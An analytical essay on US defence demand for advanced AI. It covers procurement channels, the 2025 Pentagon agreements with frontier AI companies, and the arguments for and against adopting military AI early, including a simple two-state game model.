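# Government and military demand for advanced AI and the incentives to adopt it early

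## What early adoption means and how defence bodies acquire AI

In defence policy, early adoption of artificial intelligence means bringing a new AI capability into regular official use soon after it exists, either before rivals do or before the usual testing and buying cycle would allow. A navy that fields a tool in one year instead of its usual six has moved early by its own standards but may still trail a rival that took three months. Many officials and analysts believe that defence bodies have strong reasons to move first, and this belief now underlies orders, budgets and contracts, most visibly in the United States.

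Defence and security bodies want AI for different purposes. Armed forces plan operations, move supplies and choose targets. Intelligence services collect far more material than their analysts can read, and want help translating and sorting it. Cyber agencies look for software flaws to repair or exploit, while homeland security agencies screen travellers and protect infrastructure. These bodies also differ in how much they disclose. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publishes contract notices and budget tables, while intelligence agencies publish very little. Even in the Pentagon's tables, unnamed classified programmes account for $37.2 billion of the $210.4 billion in research money for fiscal 2026 (Department of War, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)*, 2026). Totals of military AI spending compiled from public records are therefore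 incomplete.

"Advanced AI" is a loose label that covers both narrow systems and frontier models. Narrow systems include programs that recognise vehicles in aerial images or steer a drone through the last stretch of its flight after jamming has cut the radio link. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date, and a single one can summarise intercepts, write code and draft a supply plan. A handful of companies build these models and sell them to civilians too. Early adoption of drone guidance therefore mostly means building something that did not exist before, while early adoption of frontier models mostly means letting staff use, on government networks and data, something close to what civilian customers can already buy.

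### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

The American effort began with narrow systems. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to pick out objects in drone video, a task analysts had done by eye. The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to spread such tools across the services, and in 2022 merged that centre with several data and software offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

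The Pentagon does not appear to have rushed to adopt generative AI. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a high-level Pentagon group called Task Force Lima studied the technology for almost 18 months before endorsing further investment, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025). In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, and a companion framework ruled out some uses. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements with four frontier AI companies in mid-2025.

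In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to its staff, beginning with Google's Gemini. Later that month it announced that it would add models from Elon Musk's company xAI in early 2026, for all military and civilian personnel (Ashraf, 2025, *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk's xAI To Power Military AI Platform*).

### From statement to reliance

An incentive is a reason to adopt AI, demand is willingness to pay for it, and adoption happens only when people use it in their work. People arguing about military AI often confuse the three. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) complains that the commands most in need of faster decision tools are often the least able to afford them. His company, Onebrief, sells such tools, so he has an interest in saying this, but a command can have a strong incentive without demand, as he describes.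 Conversely, a department may buy AI to cut clerical costs without a rival in mind, so spending alone does not prove a race.

Between an official's speech and a force that depends on a tool lie several stages, and a project can die at any of them.

| Stage | What has happened | What can stop the project here |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | An official announces an intention | Nobody attaches money or a deadline |
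| Budget request | An agency asks the legislature for funds | Legislators refuse, cut or delay |
| Appropriation | The legislature grants the funds | The money expires, or something more urgent takes it |
| Contract ceiling | Buyer and supplier fix the most the contract may pay | The buyer never takes up its options |
| Obligation | The buyer legally commits a sum | The prototype fails, or the buyer cancels |
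| Authorization to operate | Security officials formally approve the system for a government network | Approval covers only one network, or lapses |
| Access | Staff may open the tool | Commanders restrict it, or the supplier objects to a use |
| Use | Staff do work with it | They find it unreliable and go back to old methods |
| Reliance | The work would suffer without it | A ban, an outage or a bad error forces a replacement |

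Budget requests can fail without drama. The administration built parts of its 2027 plan on roughly $350 billion in defence money from a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Lackey writes that by July 2026 leading Republican appropriators had responded negatively to the idea.

Before officials authorize a company's software to run, the company has to document what the software contains and how it handles security. Washington Technology's *DOD's $66B IT budget pivots to AI and efficiency* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a coming process in which an outside assessor checks the supplier's list of software components, the supplier uploads the certified paperwork to a Pentagon database, and AI tools analyse it to inform the approval decision. Classified networks have stricter requirements. The Pentagon labels the classified environments that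 host cloud and AI services Impact Levels 6 and 7, and a model's approval for ordinary office networks does not automatically carry over to them.

Reliance is the hardest stage to observe, because it tends to show only when somebody takes the tool away. Early in 2026, the US administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude, which Fortune (2026) described as the only frontier model then running on classified military networks. Anthropic had refused to sign a follow-up agreement for classified networks unless it prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The dispute was over "any lawful use" terms, under which the supplier may not forbid uses that the law allows. The Pentagon also cancelled the company's contract, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. Yet US Central Command, the headquarters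 for the Middle East, used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report repeated in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). This looks like reliance, but it could also be inertia, since the war began on 28 February, around the time of the break, and headquarters do not usually change software in the opening days of a campaign.

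### Kinds of money and contract

American law ties each defence dollar to a purpose, and software fits the purposes badly.

Operations money (formally, operation and maintenance) pays for running the forces day to day: repairs, exercises, flying hours, subscriptions. Lackey says commands buy most of their fielded software with it, so a planning tool competes with training for funds. The costs of the Iran war had already forced the Navy to cut exercises and flight hours by the time he wrote. Operations money also normally expires after a year. The Department of Defense's *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (2025) includes a request that Congress let five per cent of it last for two years, and quotes a reform commission's complaint that expiry pushes managers to commit funds hurriedly before the deadline. A contract signed in September,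 the last month of the American fiscal year, may therefore reflect expiring funds more than strategic urgency about China.

Research money pays for developing and testing technology the forces do not yet use. It suits a prototype but is awkward for a subscription that a whole headquarters needs next month. In July 2025 officials needed further approval to move more than $15 million between budget lines. For research, the limit was $15 million or 20 per cent of the line, whichever was lower.

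Software is never really finished, so it makes little sense to fund its development, purchase and maintenance separately. Congress has allowed one pilot programme that covers all three from a single budget. The programme had $1.62 billion in fiscal 2026, less than one per cent of the research budget, and the request for 2027 is $1.99 billion. The 2026 figure is nearly double the $866 million of 2025, but some of the growth may come from relabelling existing work. According to HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities*, a data-platform programme for which the Pentagon requested $402.8 million in 2026 gathers earlier efforts under the pilot.

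For frontier AI, the Pentagon has favoured prototype agreements, a type of what the law calls an "other transaction". The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that these agreements bind both sides like any contract but are not subject to the ordinary federal procurement rules. In 2017 Congress told the secretary of defense to establish a preference for using them in prototyping where appropriate, a requirement that is now in the U.S. Code. The Pentagon can use one if a "non-traditional" contractor, roughly a firm without recent work under the full defence accounting rules, plays a significant part. The *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, lists this as one of several alternative conditions.

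Prototype agreements are attractive because they can lead to a production contract without another competition. Under the rules in the Department of Defense's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024), an agency may award one this way if it chose the company by competition and the prototype succeeds. Losing bidders have limited recourse because the Government Accountability Office, which hears protests over federal contracts, has concluded that it generally lacks jurisdiction over these agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* covers this point and the exceptions. A prototype agreement therefore works rather like an option, since the buyer pays a little now and can move quickly to a large purchase later.

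### The agreements of 2025

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling". Breaking Defense reported a total of $800 million, but warned that this assumed the CDAO would take up every option on all four agreements.

The legal notices give a much smaller number. In the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), each award has a value of $200,000,000 and an obligation at signing of $1,999,998, in research money. OpenAI's terms were the same, although its notice is a month older and appears in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). Added together, the Pentagon committed just under $8 million at signing, or one per cent of the headline. (xAI's name is missing from the notices. A company called AIQ Phase LLC stands in its place, and since xAI announced its own award that same day, as Axios'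 *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported, the two are very probably the same award. That is an inference.)

By 31 March 2026, total obligations under the OpenAI agreement were still $2.0 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record. The agreement's potential value had risen by one dollar, and its end date had moved to June 2027. The later date somewhat weakens a contrast Breaking Defense (2025) drew when OpenAI won the award, between a completion date about a year away and big Pentagon technology contracts that spread their headline sums over as much as a decade. In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a much less well-known agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists its value as $3.5 million, all of it obligated at signing, which is more than was obligated at signing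 for any of the four awards.

The $2 million obligation was a poor guide to how much AI was in use, just as the ceiling was a poor guide to spending. It covers a single agreement, and money under other agreements or through other suppliers would not appear in its record. Anthropic said when it announced its award that its earliest national security deployments had begun more than a year before, so in its case use preceded the contract. Within eight months Claude was on classified networks and, if the reporting is right, in use in a war.

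The contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit help explain what the Pentagon wanted for such a modest sum. Prototypes were the main item, and OpenAI called its part a "pilot program". But all four companies also agreed to brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, take part in simulated crises, and forecast risks so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". So some of the demand was for foresight, which a department might reasonably buy before deciding to deploy anything.

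The same papers commit the companies to give feedback on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts tend to play up a supposed AI arms race. This concern extends beyond safety, because if the companies help shape the Pentagon's view of how urgently it needs AI, that view is weaker evidence that the need is urgent.

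### Where the disagreement lies

Supporters of early adoption believe that a force which learns to use frontier models first will make decisions faster and keep improving while its rivals catch up. Sceptics argue that rivals can buy or copy similar models within months, so they doubt there is much first-mover advantage, meaning a gain from adopting first that lasts after rivals have adopted too. A third camp would wait, arguing that unreliable tools do harm in war and that a late buyer gets a better product and can learn from other people's accidents.

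The value of adopting early depends largely on how long a lead lasts, and on whether the model is scarce or adoption capacity is, meaning the money and organisational flexibility a force needs to turn a technology into military effect. If capacity is scarce, a force may gain by starting early even when the model itself gives it no lead, because reorganising takes years. The camps also disagree about what rivals will do. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond, so a hurried adopter could end up with the same relative position and worse-tested weapons. Much of the buying might also have happened without any rival, because offices everywhere are buying the same software.

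## The case for adopting early

Most people who make this case come from the American defence establishment, and some have ties to firms that sell to it. Michèle Flournoy, who once ran policy at the Pentagon, makes it briefly in *AI Is Already at War* (2023), an essay reprinted in her statement to the US Senate. In the essay, she discloses that she has advised two firms whose AI she praises. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics, made the case at much greater length. It approved its final report in March 2021 and wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021).

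Current officials are blunter. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's line that "speed wins" and Vice President Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They collect these statements in order to attack them. Six arguments with different premises lie behind the slogans, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

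### Relative power

Military strength is relative, so if AI adds to it, a rival's adoption weakens a force that has not itself changed. Flournoy applies this to China, which she says is working hard to surpass the United States in military AI. If China succeeds, she argues, its forces might operate faster than American forces can, and its cyber and electronic attacks on American networks would become more dangerous. She thinks an American pause is impossible because the mathematics is public and the skills have spread. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the commission. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they argued for adoption on defensive grounds, writing that the country could not defend itself against AI-enabled threats without AI throughout its own forces.

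The history of industrialisation offers some support for adopting early. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China six and India less than two, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, uses these figures in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) to show that early industrialisers gained a great deal. But the gains took a century and came through whole economies, and Scharre expects the larger long-run benefits of AI to come from civilian uses. The precedent is therefore a good reason for a country to want a productive AI economy, but a much weaker reason for a military headquarters to buy a chatbot this year.

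The standard objection to adopting early is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis put into its usual form in 1978. With AI, one state fields better planning and targeting software, perhaps only to defend itself. Its rival cannot tell what the software is for, assumes the worst and fields its own, leaving the balance of power unchanged. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that AI makes the problem worse because nobody can count it. Missiles are visible from satellites, but progress in AI is in data, code and private computing clusters. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race helps to produce one, since each side reads the other's investment as proof of hostile intent.

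None of this requires an arms race in the strict sense. Scharre uses a 1979 definition under which military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a historical norm of four or five per cent. American defence spending on AI research in fiscal 2020 was about $5 billion by one estimate, or 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that the share was still roughly one per cent, and that the real contest was over which side's organisations could absorb the technology.

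Supporters of early adoption have a decent reply, which Scharre takes from the political scientist Charles Glaser. Making a rival less secure may deter it, so doing so is not bad in itself. The harm comes from the rival's response, and in some situations competing is rational even when the rival will respond. A state therefore has to consider what its rival would have done anyway. If China would adopt regardless, American restraint does not avoid the dilemma and only adds a disadvantage. This seems right to the extent that the premise about China is right, but it is mainly a reason not to be last. The remaining arguments are meant to show why a state should be first.

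### Speed of decision

Flournoy expects that the first force to adopt AI at scale will make decisions faster and with better information. Its commanders could act before the enemy had time to respond, which she thinks might be decisive. According to NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, a sensor's data now usually passes through a series of people before it reaches a weapon that can hit the target. AI would save time by taking over some of those steps and, later, by linking many sensors and weapons at once.

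Scharre has described how competition over speed could push people out of combat decisions altogether, even if no government wants that. Since at least the 1980s, some warships have had an automatic air defence mode that the crew can switch on when missiles arrive too fast for people to react. Scharre expects machine control to expand over several decades, with each side adding automation because the other has, until thousands of drones on both sides are reacting to one another along an entire front. People would then be like a coach on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but unable to intervene in a particular engagement. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for human thought a battlefield "singularity", and some American writers call it "hyperwar".

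In 2016, Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that turned out to make decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

Both sides could end up in a war that neither can control. Scharre compares this to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and prices collapse before anyone understands why. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading, but nobody can halt a war this way. Wargames run in late 2019 by RAND, an American research institute, offer some evidence of the risk. The speed of AI-guided unmanned systems occasionally led to inadvertent escalation in these games, according to Security Management's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*.

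But RAND's researchers also concluded that in a long crisis each side could have strong incentives to use autonomous systems early and extensively. Because each state faces these incentives separately, pointing out the danger they share does not remove the incentives. The commission drew the same conclusion in its *Final Report Executive Summary*, calling it "an invitation to disaster" to face adversaries operating at machine speed without using AI.

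The premise in Work's question, that a faster side wins even when its decisions are worse, is more open to challenge. It is plausible for shooting down missiles, where a late decision is worthless. It is much less clear for choosing which bridge to attack, and Scharre thinks that people and machines together would currently make the best decisions. There is little evidence from combat either way. Forces have seldom used the automatic modes of air defences in war, and American Patriot batteries were involved in a couple of friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Defence bodies buy both narrow systems that guide weapons and frontier models that can draft plans, and the argument is stronger for the narrow systems, where milliseconds matter. A frontier model that drafts a plan saves hours of staff work, but an advantage of a few hours does not force anyone to remove the commander.

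### Learning by use

According to this argument, acquiring the model is the easy part. The commission said future advantage would depend on the amount and quality of a force's data, its algorithms, its networks, its weapons and its ideas about how to fight with them. A force can buy algorithms, but it has to build up most of the rest by working with the tools, so a rival that starts three years later will be roughly three years behind in skill even if it buys an identical model.

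Scharre similarly argues that with earlier inventions such as tanks and aircraft, working out how to use them mattered more than having them first or having the best ones. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, found the same emphasis in interviews with national security leaders. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation, and compared a force that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Another interviewee thought that officials already had enough information about AI but lacked the "visceral" belief in it that comes only from using it. Pruet and colleagues work at OpenAI, which benefits when officials try its products, but their historical comparison with electricity is fair, since factories at first used it as a direct substitute for centralised mechanical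 power.

Flournoy goes further, likening military AI to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and predicting "exponential advances" for whichever military first builds AI into its operations. If this were true, an early lead would keep widening. She gives several reasons to expect an advantage, such as more resilient networks and control of drone swarms, but none shows that military learning compounds.

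Another problem is that using a system does not always produce good data. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks. The KGB judged its officers on how much they reported, so the officers fed the system bogus reports. Scharre tells the story as a warning about AI that forecasts attacks, but it applies to learning by use in general. A force learns from experience when it can find out whether the tool was right. In peacetime it often cannot, and it may wait decades for a test comparable to the one companies get from their markets every day.

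The best reply is Kreps's argument that the sooner militaries test how reliable these systems are, the sooner they can agree on how to handle known failures, much as they do with aircraft maintenance records. Some of this testing can be done in peacetime. For example, a logistics officer can check this week whether a model's supply plan was good.

The argument for adopting early supports giving many people early access and letting them experiment, but it gives much less support to relying on the technology early. Starting one stage early also does not bring the other stages forward. The Pentagon put the F-35 fighter into production before its first test flight, and the programme still took 25 years from conception to operational deployment. Theories of adoption capacity explain why some forces absorb new technology much faster than others, and they can make a late start look less harmful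 than this argument implies.

### Cyber operations

If one state obtains a model that finds previously unknown flaws in widely used software, it can find and fix them in its own systems. It can also search the software a rival depends on and save the flaws it finds for later attacks. By the time the rival gets a comparable model, the first state will have fixed many of its own flaws, and intruders may already be in the rival's systems.

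Scharre expects the military to adopt AI fastest in cyber operations, because AI already operates in software and these operations don't require moving fuel or ammunition. Defenders are also under pressure to adopt it. A task force of law enforcement, intelligence agencies and private companies fought the Conficker worm through several variants, each designed by people. Malware that could adapt by itself would leave defenders far less time between versions. The commission said that human operators would not keep up with AI-enabled cyber attacks unless they had AI too.

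A lead in AI is hard to keep because rivals can copy or steal the technology. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson recount that the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same approach four months later, partly because o1 had shown that it could work. They also cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms ran more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. Rivals could also steal a model outright. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, reports a RAND finding that frontier AI companies are years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers. A government that counts on a model for an advantage may therefore find that its rival has the same model.

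Even a short lead in AI models can be valuable in cyber defence, because a flaw that its owner repairs in March is of no use to an attacker who discovers it in July. This makes cyber defence one of the few areas where a temporary lead could bring a lasting gain, and it is one reason governments want access to models before their release.

The defensive gain depends on people installing the patches, which hospitals and water companies are often slow to do. Governments must also choose between exploiting a flaw and having it fixed. Much of the software is commercial and runs in both countries, so telling the publisher about a flaw also helps the rival, while keeping it secret leaves the government's own citizens exposed. Offensive gains also fade faster than defensive ones, since the rival can use its own model to find and fix the flaws.

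### Decisive advantage

The most ambitious argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems armed forces have used so far. It usually involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do a very broad range of tasks at or above human level with some independence. If an AI system can do AI research, it can help build a better system, which does the research faster still. Through this self-improvement, a lead of a few months might grow until a rival could not close it.

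Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Pruet and colleagues say his essay and the later scenario *AI 2027* examine how rapid progress could turn even a small initial lead into a decisive advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accepted much of the premise in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) but drew a different conclusion. According to Pruet and colleagues, they argued that the prospect of one state dominating, or losing control of its AI, would be so unacceptable a threat that states need a new security regime. Citing the paper simply as a reason to hurry leaves out that conclusion.

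RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd (2025) list five hard national security problems that AGI could pose. Two support the case for moving quickly, namely "wonder weapons" that suddenly give their first owner a large advantage and a broader shift in the balance of power. The other three are non-experts building weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with their own agency that threaten security, and greater instability between states. Moving faster does not obviously help with these three and may well make them worse.

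Arbel and Tokson dispute that self-improvement would give a durable lead. It would do so only if its returns were exponential, they argue, and so far performance has risen with the logarithm of the resources put in, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computing power. They expect hardware and electricity to become the bottleneck, and a rival to catch up soon after its own systems start improving themselves. This is a reasonable reading of the trend, but the trend could change, as their opponents predict.

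The political scientist James Fearon asks instead what a winner could do with the lead. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would let a state escape nuclear deterrence only if it made possible a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to work without a full rehearsal, and the target could multiply decoys or cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate state might smuggle bombs in. Fearon points to North Korea, which has about seven per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He argues that crises between nuclear powers are contests of willingness to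 run risks, which the richer side can lose.

Pruet and colleagues give an example that could serve as a reply to Fearon. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have gained a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. This would matter enormously, because submarines deter by being hard to find. But they are only one leg of a nuclear arsenal, and Fearon's argument requires only that some weapons survive, so I find him more persuasive on conquest. He does concede that weaker deterrents could set off an expensive and dangerous scramble to restore them. Beliefs alone may also do damage, because a government that thinks its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent has a reason to attack first.

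Predictions of when advanced AI will arrive vary widely. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. In the same volume, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away.

Even if the argument is right, it is mainly about which country builds the most capable AI, and a defence ministry could adopt today's models quickly without changing that. The argument bears on military adoption because a country that had never learned to put AI to use might waste its lead. Fearon notes that a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm still needs factories, and then thousands of decisions before a force can fight with it.

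### Savings in staff and money

Governments have reasons to adopt AI early even without a rival. Flournoy describes software that shows air force leaders how another squadron of F-35s would affect personnel, bases and aircraft availability, and programs that use sensor data to predict when a ship or jet will need maintenance. Intelligence analysts used to watch thousands of hours of drone video to find a particular vehicle, and a trained model can usually find it in seconds or minutes. NSCAI's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* ranked intelligence as the mission that would benefit most from rapid adoption, because the volume of data was threatening to overwhelm analysts. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a Harvard study group, suggests that AI could also reduce the number of analysts needed to write a wargame.

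A sceptic can argue that the savings will be just as good two years later, when the product will probably be better and cheaper. Supporters of early adoption reply that each year of delay permanently loses a year of savings. Flournoy complains that a tool that appears in 2023 should not have to wait for the 2025 budget.

The size of the savings is harder to establish. Flournoy gives no figure, and the analysts she describes stay on the payroll and spend the time they gain on judgement and interpretation. Their office gets more output for the same wages, which is valuable but hard to see in a budget. Someone also has to check the model's work, and if the model is prone to mistakes, checking can use up much of the time saved. Still, this may be the easiest of the six arguments to test, since an office can measure how long a task takes before and after adopting the tool.

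### A two-state game

A simple game between two states, with illustrative numbers, shows where these arguments conflict. Each state decides whether to adopt now or wait, without knowing what the other will do. If both wait, each gets 3. If both adopt, each gets 2, because both bear the burden of competing and neither gains an advantage. If only one adopts, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each adopter also loses c, the expected harm from accidents, which is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the harm it would do.

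| One state's payoff | Rival waits | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 3 | 0 |
| It adopts | 4 − c | 2 − c |

If the rival waits, adopting is better when 4 − c is more than 3, which means c must be below 1. If the rival adopts, adopting is better when 2 − c is more than 0, which means c must be below 2.

If c is below 1, adopting is better whatever the rival does. With c at 0.5, both states adopt and get 1.5 each, though each would get 3 if both waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it shows that someone can believe in the security dilemma and still advise their own government to adopt. If c is above 2, waiting is better whatever the rival does.

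When c is between 1 and 2, each state does best to match the other. If c is 1.5, each state gets 3 if both wait and 0.5 if both adopt, and in either case neither gains by changing its choice alone. The better choice then depends on p, the probability that the rival adopts. Adopting yields 4 − 2p − c on average and waiting yields 3 − 3p, so adopting is better when p is greater than c − 1. If c is 1.5, a state should adopt if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so. If c is 1.2, it should adopt if it thinks the probability is greater than one in five.

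In this middle range, talk of a race can do harm because it raises each side's estimate of p. Kreps wants governments and companies to make their progress observable, through published test results or the size of their computing clusters. Such signs could lower p when a rival is holding back, but they could also raise it.

The payoff for adopting alone is as contentious as c, the loss from accidents. Suppose a lead brings nothing lasting and this payoff is 3 instead of 4. Then going first isn't worthwhile for any c above zero, though following a rival still makes sense while c is below 2. Now suppose the decisive-advantage writers are right, so that adopting alone is worth 10 and being left behind is worth -10. Then adopting is best whatever the rival does if c is below 7, and best against a rival that adopts if c is below 12. Someone who accepts those numbers will hardly care about ordinary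 accidents, so the case for adopting early depends heavily on whether Fearon's objection succeeds.

The other arguments fit the same model. Savings go to every adopter, so they reduce c. Learning by use raises the payoff for adopting alone if the late starter stays behind. Accidents that harm both states, such as an unintended escalation, may not slow adoption. If a rival's adoption lowers a state's payoff by 0.5 whether or not that state adopts too, both of its options get worse by the same amount and its best choice is unchanged. The two states then rush to adopt as before and end up with lower payoffs.

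Real competition is more complicated than this model. An essay in TIME lists several factors that would change the game, including how much a slower pace improves safety and how far one side's precautions protect everyone. In models of safety under competition, the risk depends on how fast each side moves, whereas here c is fixed.

Supporters of speed generally assume that c is small compared with the cost of falling behind. The commission told senior leaders to accept more uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies, and Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. Flournoy, who is more careful, wants a very high bar for safety wherever AI plays a part in the use of force. She warns that after one very bad failure, troops may stop trusting the tools and legislators may ban them. These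 reactions also belong in c, because they would undo the adoption. In an article summarised by his research centre, CNAS (2019), Scharre argued that the real danger for each country is rushing out unsafe AI, more than falling behind. He has since admitted to TIME that his concern about accidents is a minority view in the national security community.

Armed forces accept a lot of accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly 32 per cent of all deaths in the forces. Scharre worries more that an institution in a hurry will misjudge its risks. Under schedule pressure, the Pentagon programme developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

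## The case that being first matters less than claimed

In the two-state game, adopting alone benefits a state only if it gains something its rival cannot soon match. Many scholars of military innovation doubt that AI will provide much of this, because they expect the technology to spread quickly and armed forces to take far longer to learn how to use it. Other sceptics raise a logically independent doubt about the motive for buying AI. They suspect that defence bodies would buy much the same AI even if China had none, because companies want contracts and officials want budgets.

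### Adoption capacity and the aircraft carrier

Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but gained less from it than the United States and Japan did. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so it mostly saw the carrier's planes as a way to spot targets for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and realised that a carrier could be a moving airfield and attack on its own.

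According to the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, described in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), how fast a military innovation spreads, and whom it helps, depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The financial cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology has civilian buyers, who help to spread it. The organisational change is harder when an innovation alters what a force regards as its main job, or lowers the standing of the people who run the force, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Forces that are young, spend heavily on research and define their job broadly find such changes easier.

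If an innovation is expensive but fits the existing organisation, rich forces adopt it and stay ahead. If it requires a force to reorganise, the leading power is at particular risk of failing to do so, because its senior officers built their careers on the old way of fighting. If it is cheap and easy to absorb, everyone soon has it and adopting it first brings little advantage.

The carrier was expensive and disruptive. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and Horowitz judged in 2018 that China was only beginning to become competent after 20 years of work. Supporters of early adoption can also use this example, because although Britain gained little from having the ship first, the United States was the first to learn to fight with it and gained a lead that rivals found extremely hard to close.

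A short-lived lead in method can also matter if war comes while it lasts. By the middle of the nineteenth century every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph. Prussia was the first to combine them to move an army quickly, and it had won its war with France by the time other armies had reorganised to do the same. In 1940 the Germans, French and British all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had worked out a better way of using them together.

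### Will military AI spread like the railway or like stealth?

In one of two ways that Horowitz thought military AI could develop, the programs that armed forces need closely resemble commercial ones. Companies then spread the technology by selling it, competitors abroad copy it for profit, and researchers publish much of their work. Google, for example, released TensorFlow, its software for building AI systems, to the public in 2015. Railways spread this way in the nineteenth century. Merchants wanted fast shipping, so dense networks appeared around the world and no army could keep an advantage in railways for long. If AI spread the same way, Horowitz thought, advanced forces with AI of similar quality might compete by fielding large numbers of cheap drones.

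In the other case, the most important uses, such as a program that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, have no obvious civilian counterpart. Even image recognition, which does have one, needs extra protection in war because an enemy will try to deceive or hack it. Rivals would then have to steal the technology or reinvent it, as they have with stealth, the design methods that hide aircraft from radar. The first mover could keep a substantial lead, though Horowitz noted that stealth has been unusually hard to copy.

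Private companies build most frontier models, and Chinese companies produce comparable ones within months. American planners also act as though civilian industry will develop much of the technology they need. At a hearing in May 2026, an Army official said his service had accepted risk in its research budget for autonomy and for command and communications because it intended to rely on commercial investment there. An Air Force official said her service had taken "near-term risk" in AI for aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones, while significantly increasing funding for hypersonic weapons. Both statements appear in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026).

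The rest of a military AI system is harder to copy than the model. The Cipher Brief opinion article *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* points out that OpenAI's models reach the Pentagon only through the cloud, so troops cannot build them into weapons or field equipment. An enemy would try to cut that connection early in a war. Making AI work with classified data and old command systems on a battlefield where communications are jammed is the kind of problem that Horowitz expected to favour whoever solves it first.

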